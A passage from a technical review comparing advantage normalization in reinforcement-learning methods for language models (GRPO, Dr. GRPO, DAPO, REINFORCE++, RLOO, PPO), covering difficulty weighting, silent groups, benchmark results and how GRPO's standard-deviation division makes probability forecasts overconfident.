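If the goal is the highest average success rate, dividing by the standard deviation biases training. Suppose one update could raise a problem's success rate from 50% to 52%, and another could raise a different problem's from 5% to 6%. The first adds twice as much expected reward, but the second increases the arcsine objective more (0.044 versus 0.040), so training favors the second.

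Dividing by the standard deviation also gives very easy problems as much weight as very hard ones. Going from 94% to 95% counts as much as going from 5% to 6%, so the division is hard to defend as an emphasis on hard problems. It also gives the largest advantages to rare successes, which are the most likely to be grading errors. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half the accepted answers are wrong on a problem with a true success rate of 1%, compared with about one in a hundred at a success rate of 50%. Bay and Yearick do not examine grading errors. Separately, the division can make a model overconfident.

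The argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that hard problems otherwise contribute little to training. At a success rate of 5%, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so the hard problem's average update is about a fifth as large for a similar contrast. Developers usually care more about what the model can do after training than about its average score on the training problems, and the model may learn more from a problem it rarely solves than from one it already solves half the time. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the hard problem's average update to 44% of the other's in very large groups, but only to 25% in groups of eight.

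Bay and Yearick note that both objectives reach their maximum when the model solves every problem, but differ in how they divide effort among problems before then. If the model could eventually solve every problem, the choice of objective would affect only the order in which it learned them. A real model has limited training and shares its weights across problems, so the choice can also affect which problems it ends up solving.

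Developers who want to emphasize only hard problems can do so directly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyze a version that multiplies GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong responses in the group. In large groups, the weight becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 4.4 at a success rate of 5%, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%. They show that this version maximizes

$$\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The second term is largest at $p=0.5$. They interpret it as a regularizer that keeps the policy exploring other solutions by discouraging it from putting all its probability on the answers it already gets right. In their analysis, the prioritized sampling used for the model Kimi 1.5 has effectively the same objective.

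### How much the weights shift on real problems

The practical effect depends on how many training problems are very easy or very hard. Bay and Yearick estimated it from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as extreme if the success rate was below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, extreme problems account for 13.9% of the total update size without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

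These figures describe one fixed model and assume that all problems have contrasts of the same size. They also overstate the shift at practical group sizes. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation raised the share for extreme problems from 14.3% to 17.0%.

The simulation had 6,000 artificial problems with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. Each problem had a single adjustable number that determined its success rate. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of problems that started out hardest was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO.

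Some of that gap may come from GRPO's larger steps rather than from a different balance between problems. Since $\sigma$ is never above 0.5, GRPO's update is at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's for every mixed group when the learning rates are equal. If Dr. GRPO's learning rate were raised to match GRPO on evenly split problems, GRPO's average update on the hardest problems would be at most 1.4 times as large as Dr. GRPO's. AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, largely cancels such differences in overall scale. The simulated problems also shared no weights, so progress on one could not affect another. The result shows how the formulas behave over many steps, but it is weak evidence about language models.

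### Silent groups

Neither GRPO nor Dr. GRPO learns anything from a silent group, one whose responses all have the same reward. The probability of a silent group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, this is under 1% for a problem with a success rate of 50%, but 66% for one with a success rate of 5%. A group of 16 reduces the latter figure to 44%, and a group of 64 reduces it to 4%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math:

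| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups that are silent | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the formula's 44%. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded every time on another 7.2%. Larger groups would help little with these problems, at least until the model changes.

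DAPO deals with silent groups through dynamic sampling. It samples more groups than it needs, discards those that are all correct or all wrong, and fills the batch with mixed ones. Every group in the batch then contributes to the update, but generating the discarded responses still takes computation. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this method learned fastest per step but sampled 3.5 times as many responses.

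This drawback tends to grow during training, because the model answers more problems correctly on every attempt. In DAPO's training log, the share of problems with only correct responses rises over time. Bay and Yearick's formula reproduces the shape of that curve reasonably well, although a generic curve that levels off fits slightly better.

PPO with a critic can learn from a problem even when all the responses to it get the same reward, because it compares each reward with the critic's prediction instead of with the other responses' rewards. But if the model never solves a problem, an accurate critic predicts a reward of 0, so the advantages are also 0.

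Bay and Yearick also calculate how large a group must be for its average update to come within 5% of the large-group limit. It needs 11 responses at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. They conclude that a uniform group size gives too few samples to the easiest and hardest problems. This standard makes sense only if the arcsine weights are wanted. Without the division, a group of eight already gives 87.5% of the true gradient on average at every success rate. Larger groups still reduce noise and the chance that all responses get the same reward and produce no update, but they are not needed to balance the weights across problems.

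### Do correct answers to hard problems get too little credit?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, seem to find a bias against hard problems. They prove that group methods underestimate the advantages of responses to problems with success rates below 50% and overestimate them above 50%. Their main theorem is about the advantage without division by the standard deviation, and it covers only mixed groups.

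Take a problem with a success rate of 5% and groups of eight. The correct baseline is 0.05, but a mixed group contains at least one correct response, so its mean reward is at least 0.125. The baseline is too high in every mixed group, and every advantage is therefore too low. Silent groups have the opposite error:

| Groups | Probability | Average baseline | Average error in the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
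| All wrong | 66% | 0 | +0.050 |
| Mixed | 34% | 0.149 | −0.099 |
| All groups together | 100% | 0.050 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues state that the average error over all groups is zero. They leave out silent groups because these produce no update. But updates of zero still count toward the average, and leaving them out would mean the average update is no longer proportional to the true gradient.

Their more specific result is that a correct response to a hard problem gets too little credit. With the exact success rate as the baseline, its advantage would be $1-p$. In a mixed group, the average is

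$$\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{\,G-1}}$$

For eight responses and any success rate below 50%, this is between 87.5% and 88.2% of the proper credit. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the constant $(G-1)/G$. RLOO removes this constant, which brings the credit to between 100% and 100.8%. The constant is the same for every problem, so it cannot put hard problems at a disadvantage.

Easy problems look different only when we leave out the groups where every response gets the same reward. At a success rate of 90%, a correct response in a mixed group gets 168% of its proper credit on average. But 48% of correct responses are in groups with no wrong response, where they get no credit. Averaged over all groups, a correct response again gets 87.5% of its proper credit.

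On hard problems, the average update from a mixed group, one with both correct and incorrect responses, is larger than the true gradient. At a success rate of 5%, it is 2.6 times as large, because every mixed group contains at least one correct response even though only one response in 20 is correct overall. Resampling each problem until it produces a mixed group would therefore give hard problems extra weight. Replacing a group whose responses are all correct or all incorrect with a group for another randomly chosen problem leaves the relative weights unchanged.

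The shortfall is larger and varies more with the success rate when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. At a success rate of 5%, a correct response has an average advantage of 2.35 in groups of eight. The exact mean and standard deviation would give 4.36, so the response gets 54% of that credit. At a success rate of 50%, it gets about 93%. The same effect weakens the arcsine weights in small groups. Hard problems get less emphasis than the large-group formula implies, but still more than they would if the objective were the average success rate.

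Yang and colleagues also looked for the error in practice. From each of two training sets, they took 50 problems that Qwen3-4B-Base had answered correctly exactly once in eight attempts, and sampled 128 new answers to each problem. On 24 problems from one set and 15 from the other, fewer than one in eight of the new answers were correct, so the original baseline had been too high. On the remaining 26 and 35 problems, it had been about right or too low. The theorem starts from a problem's true success rate, but a trainer sees only that one answer in eight was correct, and the true rate may be above or below 12.5%.

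### Reweighting by difficulty

Yang and colleagues' remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's average success rate over recent batches. A problem counts as hard if the share $\hat p$ of correct responses in its group is below $C$, and as easy if it is above. HA-DW then multiplies each response's advantage by

$$\lambda_{\text{scale}}\;e^{\pm|\hat p-C|}$$

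where $\lambda_{\text{scale}}$ is a constant. The sign is positive for correct responses to hard problems and wrong responses to easy ones, and negative for the others. Suppose $C$ is 0.5, one of eight responses is correct, and $\lambda_{\text{scale}}$ is 1.3. The correct response's advantage is multiplied by 1.89 and each wrong response's by 0.89. HA-DW does not recover anything from silent groups, where the advantages remain zero.

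The researchers added HA-DW to GRPO, GSPO and DAPO, with groups of eight. The average scores on five mathematics tests, before and after, were:

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 → 48.7 | 47.1 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 → 52.5 | 50.2 → 51.7 | 50.7 → 53.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 → 27.1 | 24.9 → 25.8 | 26.5 → 28.1 |

Average scores on two programming tests rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points. For the 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the improvement persisted over five runs on each mathematics test. It was concentrated on hard problems, with HA-DW raising accuracy by 3.4 points on the two hardest levels of a set of 500 MATH problems and leaving scores on the easier levels similar.

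Extra sampling does not account for the gain. Doubling GRPO's group size to 16 raised the average only to 47.0. HA-DW also led to somewhat longer responses, so the researchers compared the methods again with both generating 120 million tokens. HA-DW still led by 48.0 to 46.5.

Since the average error over all groups is zero, these results are better evidence for emphasizing hard problems than for correcting a bias. Reweighting only the hard problems raised the average from 46.5 to 48.2, which is most of the full gain. All three base methods already divide by the standard deviation, so the experiments suggest that emphasis beyond the division can help, but they do not measure the effect of the division itself.

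The gain also depended on $\lambda_{\text{scale}}$. With $\lambda_{\text{scale}}$ at 1, where only the difficulty weighting acts, the average was 47.4. It peaked at 48.7 at 1.3 and fell to 47.3 at 2. This is puzzling, because $\lambda_{\text{scale}}$ multiplies every advantage equally, and the researchers used AdamW, which should largely cancel a uniform scaling.

Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of grading errors on hard problems by reversing the rewards for some of those problems during training. The average score fell from 46.5 to 43.5 with GRPO and from 48.7 to 44.1 with HA-DW, which reduced HA-DW's lead from 2.2 points to 0.6.

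## Do the corrections to GRPO hold up in broader tests?

Correcting GRPO's length and difficulty biases does not reliably raise accuracy. Both biases follow from GRPO's formulas, but when researchers corrected them across more models, datasets and amounts of computation, the effects were mostly small and sometimes negative. Short experiments are also easy to misread, because a change can make a model learn faster without improving its final performance.

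### Learning faster or ending higher

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments designed to separate speed from final performance. Most of them trained an 8-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on examples of reasoning, on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 48 problems with 16 responses each. The researchers regularly measured the success rate on 1,000 problems they had held back, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

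$$R_C=R_0+\frac{P-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{half}}/C)^n}$$

Here $R_C$ is the success rate after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the starting rate and $P$ is the final plateau. The run makes half its total gain by $C_{\text{half}}$, and $n$ sets how steep the curve is.

A smaller batch can learn faster at first but level off at a lower success rate, so a comparison stopped early can favor the wrong batch size. With 768 responses per update, the fitted curve for the final recipe, ScaleRL, reaches 70% of its total gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and levels off at a success rate of 0.610. With 2,048 responses per update, it reaches only 15% of its total gain in that time but levels off at 0.645.

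Khatri and colleagues compared averaging the loss within each response, as in GRPO; over all the tokens in a prompt's group, as in DAPO; and over all the tokens in the batch, which gives each token equal weight, as Dr. GRPO does. DAPO's rule had the highest fitted plateau. But these runs lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the fits left out the first 1,500, so each plateau is extrapolated from roughly 15 measurements.

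They also compared dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. All three performed similarly. The last two were bound to be close, because dividing by the batch's standard deviation only rescales each update, and the AdamW optimizer largely cancels such rescaling. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does change how much weight each problem gets, but only mildly with 16 responses per group. At that size, a small gain on a problem with a 5% success rate counts 1.7 times as much as the same gain on one with a 50% success rate.

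The researchers then combined the best options in ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Returning to GRPO's averaging or to the group's standard deviation left the plateau within 0.02 of ScaleRL's, the margin of error they estimated from three repeats of the same recipe. The remaining differences were modest and mainly in speed. For example, switching to DAPO's clipped loss lowered $n$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If both runs had the same $C_{\text{half}}$ of about 2,500 GPU-hours, ScaleRL would have made 91% of its gains after 8,000 GPU-hours, and the run with DAPO's loss 88%.

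Some less discussed details had larger effects, but the value of a correction depends on the rest of the training recipe. In the early experiments, computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the plateau from 0.52 to 0.61, because it reduced mismatches between the software that samples responses and the software that trains on them. Yet this too made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place.

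### One scale for the whole batch

In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a theoretical case for using the batch's standard deviation. They prove that GRPO's advantage is biased when rewards follow a normal distribution, because an unusually high reward raises its own group's standard deviation and so shrinks its advantage. A single reward barely affects the standard deviation of a batch of 1,024 responses.

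Their version for complex reasoning still subtracts the group's mean reward, but divides by a number that the whole batch shares:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r_{\text{group}}}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(r-\bar r_{\text{group}})}$$

Suppose a batch contains two problems with eight responses each. The model gets one response right on the hard problem and four right on the medium one. The shared standard deviation is 0.42, which gives these advantages:

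| Method | Hard, correct | Hard, wrong | Medium, correct | Medium, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | 2.06 | −0.29 | 1.18 | −1.18 |

A correct answer to the hard problem has 2.65 times the advantage of a correct answer to the medium one in GRPO, and 1.75 times in the other two methods. Dividing every advantage by the same number does not change their ratios, so a shared scale does not reweight problems within a batch.

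It can still give one batch more weight than another. If the same batch also contained two problems that the model always solved, their advantages of zero would lower the standard deviation to 0.30, which would make all the other advantages 41% larger.

A simpler version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch's mean reward instead of the group's, so it needs only one response per prompt. This baseline ignores how hard each problem is. In a batch with an average success rate of 50%, a problem with a success rate of 5% has a mean squared advantage of 0.25 before scaling. Using the problem's own success rate as the baseline would reduce this to 0.0475.

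The experiments in *REINFORCE++* favor batch-wide scaling, but scaling was not the only difference between the methods compared. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model to solve problems using Python code. The version of REINFORCE++ with a group mean averaged 24.1% on five competition tests, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. About 70% of that lead came from one test, AIME 2025, and GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2024. The two methods also used different formulas for the penalty on drifting from the reference model.

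In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained on only 30 AIME problems. GRPO scored 95% on these and 0% on the next year's test, while REINFORCE++ scored 71% and 2.5%. They conclude that GRPO overfits. But 2.5% of a 30-question test is less than one question, and this version of REINFORCE++ used the batch's mean as its baseline, so the two methods differed in baseline as well as scale. The gap was clearer on logic puzzles, where REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1% and GRPO 55.7%, but the baselines differed there too.

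Hu and colleagues cite ScaleRL as independent support for batch-wide scaling. Khatri and colleagues chose batch-wide scaling for ScaleRL, but they described it as only marginally better.

### Base models and tuned models

A broader comparison by a team at Alibaba (not the team that proposed Dr. GRPO) suggests that the best choice depends on the starting model. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the base and released versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The released versions had already been trained further in reasoning and following instructions. The team used easy, medium and hard training sets of 5,000 problems each, and sampled eight responses per prompt with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

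Base models learned faster and reached higher accuracy with token-level averaging, the rule DAPO uses, than with averaging within each response, especially on hard problems. On the tuned 8-billion-parameter model, averaging within each response did better in most settings. This reversal may not be reliable, because reinforcement learning raised the tuned models' accuracy by only about two points in total, which leaves little room for a difference between the rules.

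The type of starting model doesn't fully explain the reversal either, because Khatri and colleagues also started from a tuned model and found DAPO's averaging best in their first round. The length limit may matter more. Tuned Qwen3 models write long responses, and an 8,000-token limit cuts some of them off. Token-level averaging gives these unfinished responses the most weight. ScaleRL avoids much of this problem by inserting an instruction to stop reasoning and answer. On the 8-billion-parameter model, this kept cut-off responses below 5% for most of training.

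Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's, on base models of both sizes and on both easy and hard problems. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between the two. The length of training may explain why the results differ. The Alibaba runs lasted at most 500 updates, so a method that only learns faster could appear to reach better final performance.

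In a further test, the Alibaba team removed the standard deviation from batch-wide normalization. This made training on easy problems more stable and effective, and changed little on hard ones. The growing size of the updates explains this better than difficulty bias, which a divisor shared by the whole batch cannot cause. At 128 prompts per update, 500 updates amount to about 13 passes through the training set. The model soon solved nearly all the easy problems, so the standard deviation of the rewards fell, and dividing by it enlarged the remaining differences. Qi and colleagues later removed the same kind of normalization from critic-based training for a similar reason.

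The team combined the group's mean, the batch's standard deviation and token-level averaging in Lite PPO, which has no critic despite its name. It outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on the base models. DAPO also differs from it in other ways, including its clipping limits and its treatment of long responses, so the result supports the combination rather than any single correction.

### Where DAPO's gains came from

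DAPO is often cited as proof that GRPO needed correcting. It raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter base model from 30 to 50. *DAPO* gives the score after each successive change:

| Version | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| Leave responses that hit the length limit out of the loss | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 | +2 |
| Add a gradual penalty for responses close to the length limit | 41 | +3 |
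| Give every token in a group equal weight | 42 | +1 |
| Replace silent groups (dynamic sampling) | 50 | +8 |

Of DAPO's changes, only the equal weighting of tokens corrects either of the two biases, and it added one of the 20 points gained. DAPO kept the division by the group's standard deviation, which causes the other bias. Handling overlong responses added nine points, and replacing groups that provided no update added eight. Each gain depends on the changes made before it, so the order may matter, but nothing in these results suggests that the length bias was GRPO's main problem.

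Dynamic sampling, which produced the largest gain in the table, did not improve accuracy in a smaller study. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter tuned model on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown and tested it on four general benchmarks. Dynamic sampling also made each training step take over 25% longer. Lian suggests that it can discard a prompt's correct responses and leave only inferior ones to learn from, but DAPO's rule keeps or discards whole groups. A likelier reason is that the benefit depends on how many groups have responses that all receive the same reward, which varies with the model, the problems and the group size.

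With dynamic sampling turned off, DAPO had the best scores in Lian's comparison, though it tied with GRPO on one benchmark:

| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| BBH | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |

DAPO's token-level averaging produced longer responses than GRPO's averaging, but Lian found that longer responses were not necessarily more accurate. The comparison does not show that averaging caused DAPO's lead, because DAPO also had a higher clipping limit and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty strongly affected GRPO's results, which were best with a coefficient of 0.0075 or 0.01 and much worse with 0.04, the value DeepSeekMath used. A poorly tuned penalty could therefore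 make a correction look more or less effective than it is.

In ScaleRL's first round of experiments, Khatri and colleagues dropped silent groups from the batch without sampling replacements, and the fitted plateau rose. When they put these groups back into the full recipe, the plateau changed by no more than the margin of error.

### Which parts of GRPO are needed?

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, took the opposite approach and removed parts of GRPO instead of correcting them. They trained three small tuned models on 1,800 grade-school problems, with eight responses per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens. The average scores on five English mathematics tests were:

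| Version | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| GRPO without clipping | 26.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |
| GRPO with only positive advantages | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| Raw rewards, no baseline or clipping | 22.6% | 30.9% | 19.0% |

Removing the clipping did no harm. Training only on better-than-average responses left the smallest model worse than before training, and training on raw rewards did the same to the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The raw rewards were never negative, so neither version could directly make a bad response less likely. GRPO seems to need a baseline that gives bad responses negative advantages more than it needs anything else. All the versions with a group baseline kept both of the disputed divisions, so the study doesn't show whether removing those would help.

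The result on clipping may not carry over to training that takes many update steps on each batch, since clipping has no effect on the first step. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) attributes another apparent contradiction to the number of steps. One earlier study, which took 16 steps per batch, found that training should focus on the tokens the model was least certain about. Another, which took two, warned against letting unlikely tokens dominate. With few steps, unlikely tokens dominate the update because they have the largest gradients. With many steps, their probabilities change so much that clipping removes many of them, and likely tokens dominate.

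### Why else the results conflict

Graded rewards strengthen the case against dividing by the group's standard deviation. Hu and colleagues warn that when a group's rewards are nearly identical, their standard deviation is close to zero and the advantages explode. The group size limits how large the advantages can get, but the division can still make a trivial difference in score count as much as the difference between right and wrong, as it does with small drift penalties. There is less to fix with right-or-wrong rewards, which most of the experiments above used, because rewards within a group then differ only when some answers are right and others are wrong.

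Even so, group scaling was not clearly worse in the one comparison here that used a reward model's graded scores. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt scored 46.7, GRPO with four scored 46.8, and RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, scored 44.6.

Studies of group size can disagree because they hold different things constant. Lian found that GRPO improved when the group grew from two responses to four, and only slightly more at eight, but larger groups also meant more responses per update. Khatri and colleagues kept that total at 768 and found no trend in the fitted plateaus, which were 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595 for groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32.

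Chance probably explains some of the conflicts too. Three identical ScaleRL runs, tested on 1,000 problems, had plateaus that varied by up to 0.015 in either direction. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the one-point gain from DAPO's token weighting could easily be luck. Averaging over 32 attempts, as *DAPO* did, reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

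*Tricks or Traps?* reports that batch-wide normalization gave more stable improvement with a larger reward scale. But if rewards take only two values, subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same advantages whatever the two values are, so rewards of 0 and 1 have the same effect as rewards of −1 and 1. The difference must have come from something else, such as another part of the reward or random variation, and the published settings list only one random seed.

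## Does the choice of advantage change how confident a model becomes?

GRPO can make a model badly overconfident when its task is to state a probability, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Models trained with PPO or RLOO, which omit this division, stay well calibrated.

Bereket and Leskovec tested each method on questions where the best answer can be a probability. A forecast of "80%", for example, can be the best answer whether or not the event happens, while an answer in mathematics is right or wrong.

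### Rewarding a forecast

The model reads a question about an event and writes a probability $\hat p$ that it will happen. The reward is the log-likelihood of what happened: $\log\hat p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it does not. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected reward is

$$q\log\hat p+(1-q)\log(1-\hat p)$$

which is largest at $\hat p=q$. A reward with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule, because honesty is the only best policy. Another common one is the negative Brier score, which is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0).

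A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Bereket and Leskovec sort the $N$ forecasts into ten bins by size and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar y_b-\bar p_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average and $\bar y_b$ is the share of the forecast events that happened. A model that always answers 99% about events that happen 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.19.

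Forecasts can have a low ECE without being useful. If half of all events happen, a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated. The researchers therefore also measured AUROC, the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, and accuracy when any forecast above 50% counts as a yes.

### GRPO against three alternatives

The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each category, the "model" was a set of adjustable probabilities for choosing one of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99.

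The second trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on results from a large experiment. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down individual genes in cells and then measured the activity of other genes. The model had to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity. The test questions were about genes that were not in the training set. PPO used $\lambda=1$.

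| Method | ECE, artificial | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, artificial | AUROC, CRISPR | Accuracy, artificial | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 67% |

On the artificial questions, the model trained with GRPO eventually forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. True rates above one half average about 0.75, so these forecasts were too high by about 0.24, which matches the measured ECE. Accuracy hardly changed, because 75% and 99% both count as a yes, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

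PPO's clipping did not cause GRPO's high expected calibration error (ECE). With ten updates per batch instead of one, and clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.001, GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239 and no other method's rose above 0.008.

GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, but the researchers evaluated it at the same late point as the other methods to see where its forecasts would settle. Its CRISPR figure therefore shows the result of continued training, not the performance of a model that a careful developer would have released.

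In these results, training without a critic did not by itself worsen calibration. RLOO has no critic and was as well calibrated as PPO, and so was GRPO once the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### How the division rewards overconfidence

All the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, which depends on whether the event happened.

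Take an event with a probability of 0.8. Half of the group forecasts 0.8, which is correct, and half forecasts 0.9.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 0.8 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.500 |
| Reward for forecasting 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.545 |
| Standard deviation of the group's rewards | 0.059 | 0.347 | |
| Advantage of 0.9 without the division | +0.059 | −0.347 | −0.022 |
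| Advantage of 0.9 with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Without division by the spread of the rewards, the forecast of 0.9 loses almost six times as much when the event fails to happen as it gains when the event happens. The event happens only four times as often as not, so the average advantage is negative and the update favors 0.8. But the rewards are also more spread out when the event fails to happen, so GRPO divides the penalty by a larger number than the gain. Both then have a size of 1, so only their frequency matters, and the update favors 0.9. The same calculation would favor 0.95 over 0.9, and 0.99 over 0.95.

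For large groups with more varied forecasts, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the average advantage of a forecast $\hat p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A]\approx q\,\frac{\log\hat p-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+(1-q)\,\frac{\log(1-\hat p)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

The mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards are $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ if the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ if it does not. When $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are equal, dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the update. They are equal when the policy spreads its forecasts evenly between 0 and 1, so the distortion can be negligible early in training.

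It appears as the forecasts start to agree. Suppose they cluster closely around some value $m$. Near $m$, a small change in the forecast changes $\log\hat p$ at a rate of $1/m$ and $\log(1-\hat p)$ at a rate of $1/(1-m)$, so $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is about $m/(1-m)$. Training then behaves as if the odds of the event were

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{m}{1-m}$$

which is the true odds multiplied by the odds the policy already states. For the event with a probability of 0.8, the true odds are 4 to 1:

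| Forecasts cluster around | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training aims for | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.996 |

The target is correct at first, but by the time the policy reaches 0.8, the target has moved to 0.94. It keeps moving ahead of the policy until the forecasts are as extreme as the format allows. Forecasts end near 1 for events that are more likely than not and near 0 for events that are less likely than not. This pattern appears in the artificial experiment.

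Changing the scoring rule does not help. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar distortion with the Brier score and suspected that strictly proper rules in general would produce it. A short argument supports this suspicion for closely clustered forecasts. Let $S_1(\hat p)$ and $S_0(\hat p)$ be the rewards when the event does and does not happen. If the event has probability $q$, a proper rule gives the best expected reward at $\hat p=q$, so $q\,S_1'(q)+(1-q)\,S_0'(q)=0$ for every $q$. Therefore $|S_0'(m)|/|S_1'(m)|=m/(1-m)$ for any smooth proper rule, provided the slopes at $m$ are not zero.

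The distortion is worse in small groups. In a group of two, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns any difference in reward into +1 and −1, so the more extreme forecast gets the higher advantage on average, even when the policy's forecasts are widely spread. The CRISPR experiment used groups of four. A divisor shared by the whole batch, as in REINFORCE++, should avoid most of the distortion because the outcome of one question barely changes it.

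The division changes how much weight each problem gets when rewards are right-or-wrong, but with forecasts it changes the weight of the two possible outcomes of a single question, and therefore which answer is best.

### Forecasting real events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already reported this overconfidence. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with the negative Brier score as the reward. Under GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be right, since some market questions are nearly settled, but the GRPO model also gave a probability of 0 to events that were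 merely unlikely.

In that study, removing the division led some responses to mix Chinese and English or break into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for this when they trained on 100,000 more questions. After the longer training, the version without the division had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.062 for an ensemble of seven forecasts from a method with a learned baseline. So in this setting, too, good calibration did not require a learned baseline.

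Many questions have more than two possible outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to them. If outcome $k$ has a true probability $q_k$, and the rewards in a large group have a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$ when it occurs, then GRPO's update points toward the forecast

$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

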